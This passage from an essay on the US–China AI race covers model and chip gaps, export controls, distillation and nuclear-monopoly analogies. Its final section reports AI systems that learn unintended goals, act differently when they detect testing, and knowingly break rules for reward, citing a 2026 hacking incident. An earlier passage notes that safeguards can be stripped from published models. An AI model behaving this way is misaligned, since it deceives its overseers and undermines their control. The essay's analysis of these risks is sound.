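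The true gap is uncertain because companies have models they have not released. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public could use it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. No government can measure the abilities of a rival's secret AI, whereas Chinese commanders in 1996 knew that two American carrier groups were near Taiwan.

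A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leader's AI is. If progress became four times as fast, a three-month gap would cover as much progress as a one-year gap does now.

### The gap in computing power

AI companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run their models, and chips, unlike software, can't be downloaded. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much electricity its computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

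Cottier and Bye concluded that the Horinger data centre had as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much. The main Huawei chip at Horinger is about three-quarters as powerful as an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips are two and a half times as powerful. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

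The gap is also wide nationally, so it isn't limited to one pair of buildings. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

Chinese companies can still build nearly equal models because they learn from published research and American models, and rent chips abroad. They have more trouble serving large numbers of users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

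A country with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model. If those copies work as researchers, hackers or military planners, having more of them could matter more than having a model that is three months ahead.

### Discouraging rivals and reassuring allies

A company that is only two months behind has good reason to keep competing. The gap in chips is large enough to discourage competition, but Huawei has kept competing. In September 2026 it presented a faster timetable for improving its chips and connecting far more of them into single systems.

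Moonshot has partly made up for its disadvantage in chips by publishing its models' weights. Other organisations can run the models on their own computers, so the models spread further than Moonshot's own computing capacity would allow. China earlier made a similar choice when it built missiles rather than a fleet equal to America's. In both cases, the follower competed without first matching the leader's strongest resource.

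Smaller countries are more likely to give up on building their own AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe the cost of an independent national AI industry as enormous. An ally might reasonably buy American AI instead, much as Germany and Japan relied on American forces. Clancy and Naugle compare relying on another country's AI to borrowing its aircraft carriers or airfields, since the owner can withdraw access.

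An AI company could cut off a foreign customer much faster than the Pentagon could bring troops home. Allies therefore need to trust both the American government and the companies. American policy has given them some reason for doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips. Allies and industry protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

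A new rule in November 2026 formally removed most of the old one but required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The American government worried that chips sent there would end up in China. Thailand is an American treaty ally, so even a formal alliance does not guarantee easy access to chips. Published Chinese models have an advantage over American chips because nobody can take them back once a country has downloaded them.

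### Controls on chips

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium in a nuclear programme, because they are essential and very hard to make. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. But companies buy millions of chips for ordinary business, and a user can run a model on chips in another country, whereas a bomb-maker needs physical possession of the uranium.

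Chinese companies have used this gap in the controls extensively. In 2026 they could access the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign cloud services, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the total could be 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The November 2026 rule targets this rented computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is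 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would be three times the gap Raschka measured, but the forecast is too recent to test.

American policy on chip exports has also been inconsistent. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American chip companies want to sell to China, whereas no American company had much to gain from selling plutonium to North Korea.

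China already wanted to make its own chips before the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and published targets for domestic production in 2015. But the controls helped Huawei find customers, because Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to look elsewhere. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Huawei as increasingly central to China's AI industry. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger alone runs on about 113,000 Huawei chips.

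Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls also limit its ability to expand production. Denying AI technology to a follower therefore delays it and gives it a reason to make the crucial parts at home, as denial did with several nuclear programmes.

### Copying the leader

Followers can copy AI much faster than they could copy American weapons. Precision weapons took about two decades to spread from the United States to China in large numbers. A follower can download a published AI model in hours. It can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, or steal the better model's weights.

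Distillation keeps a follower close to the leader but cannot put it ahead by itself, because the better model has to exist first. It also requires access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict. Parekh reports that in November 2026 American AI companies moved to block distillation while the US government acted against smuggled and rented chips. Even a stolen model needs chips to run on, so chip controls limit how much a follower gains from copying.

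When a follower publishes its model, the technology spreads well beyond the two main rivals. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The AI Security Institute notes that people can remove the safeguards from a published model and that the developer can't recall it. Even a large lead over China would not keep such abilities away from criminals for long.

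### Fear of a decisive lead

After 1991, America's rivals feared its forces but had years to respond. The rivals of a leader in AI could have much less time if the leader's AI began to improve itself.

Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a rival would go to war over another country's lead in AI. The rival would have to attack a nuclear power, and many leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. These reasons would weaken if one country's AI was clearly improving itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. A race in AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

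The leader's computing power is also easier to find and attack than its armed forces. Cottier and Bye identified Horinger's cooling fans in commercial satellite images and could tell that some were turning. Any major government could study Colossus 2 in the same way. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

China has not so far behaved as if it expects a decisive American lead soon. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies publish some of their best models. A government that believed it was in a race for a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow that. But China could change its mind quickly, and the new American controls may encourage it to.

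### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American lead did not discourage the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The lead in AI models is more like this short lead in a new technology than like the American military lead after 1991.

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Joseph Stalin already had a small bomb programme and spies in the American one. Two weeks later, on 20 August, he put the head of his secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a far larger effort. Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, since his spies had told him it was possible, but the American success made getting one urgent.

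The United States tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium by buying up ore abroad. But Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium in defeated Germany, and mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia later supplied more. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Moscow. Beria chose to copy that design for the first Soviet test because it was known to work, although Soviet scientists had ideas for a better one.

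Washington also damaged an ally's trust. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law barring the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Allies that lose access to American AI might also decide to build their own, though few could afford to.

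In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs if an international authority took control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but it would keep them until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and rejected a system that would leave it without a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals to bargain from strength in AI face the same difficulty.

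The nuclear monopoly also brought less influence than Americans might have hoped. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, the year Stalin blockaded West Berlin. American leaders also expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue, and the two countries were soon racing to build it.

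| | American military lead after 1991 | Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Lead in AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | More than 30 years | Four years | Months for models, probably years for chips |
| Main obstacle for a follower | Money, industry and trained forces | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| How well rivals could judge it | Fairly well | Poorly | Poorly, because of unreleased models |
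| Who built it | One government and its contractors | One government | Competing companies |

Before August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, whereas Chinese companies already have AI almost as good as America's. A few bombs were enough to make attacking the Soviet Union dangerous, but nobody knows how much AI would keep the country that is behind safe. Unlike atomic bombs, AI already helps to build its successors, so the leader in AI might extend its lead instead of losing it.

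The gap in computing power is more like the American military lead after 1991. Like a large navy, it comes from a vast industry that a follower can't acquire through spying alone. The follower may stay behind for many years if progress continues to depend on scale, but the lead is likely to be as brief as the nuclear monopoly if copying and better methods matter more.

### Competition inside the leading country

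American AI companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The average gap between closed and open-weight models that year was 8 points. Within three weeks of the tie, another Anthropic model raised the record to 174.

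A national lead in AI does not give any single company time to slow down. In the 1990s the Pentagon could buy fewer weapons because no other country's military was its equal, and its contractors had to accept the decision. An AI company that paused for three months to make its system safer might still be ahead of China, but it could fall behind an American competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead that matters for safety is the gap to the nearest competitor, foreign or domestic.

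A government can restrain companies at home more easily than it can restrain another state, because it can bind them all to the same rules. Foreign competition makes this politically harder. Rendall and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it would cause the United States to lose ground. If these warnings prevent regulation, the least cautious developer could set the pace for all others, at home and abroad.

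### A leader that loses control

Unlike an aircraft carrier, an advanced AI system might pursue aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour without knowing why it behaves that way. A system that behaves well in training may have learned a goal its developers did not intend, and may act on it later. Some systems can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI can knowingly break rules to earn a reward.

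The likelihood of a serious loss of control over AI is disputed, but the possibility means that a lead in AI may not make a country safer. After 1991, the United States became safer, or at least no less safe, as its weapons improved relative to everyone else's. A country that extends its lead in AI may lose control of its systems sooner, and it would have no more advanced country to learn from.

The follower would also suffer if the leader lost control of its AI, so it has a reason to want that AI to be safe, even while it tries to catch up. The Soviet Union and the United States had a similar shared interest in preventing accidental nuclear war, and they cooperated on it while they were still racing. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety for this reason. That research would make whichever country builds the most powerful system more likely to know how to control it,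 even if the two can't agree to limit their AI.
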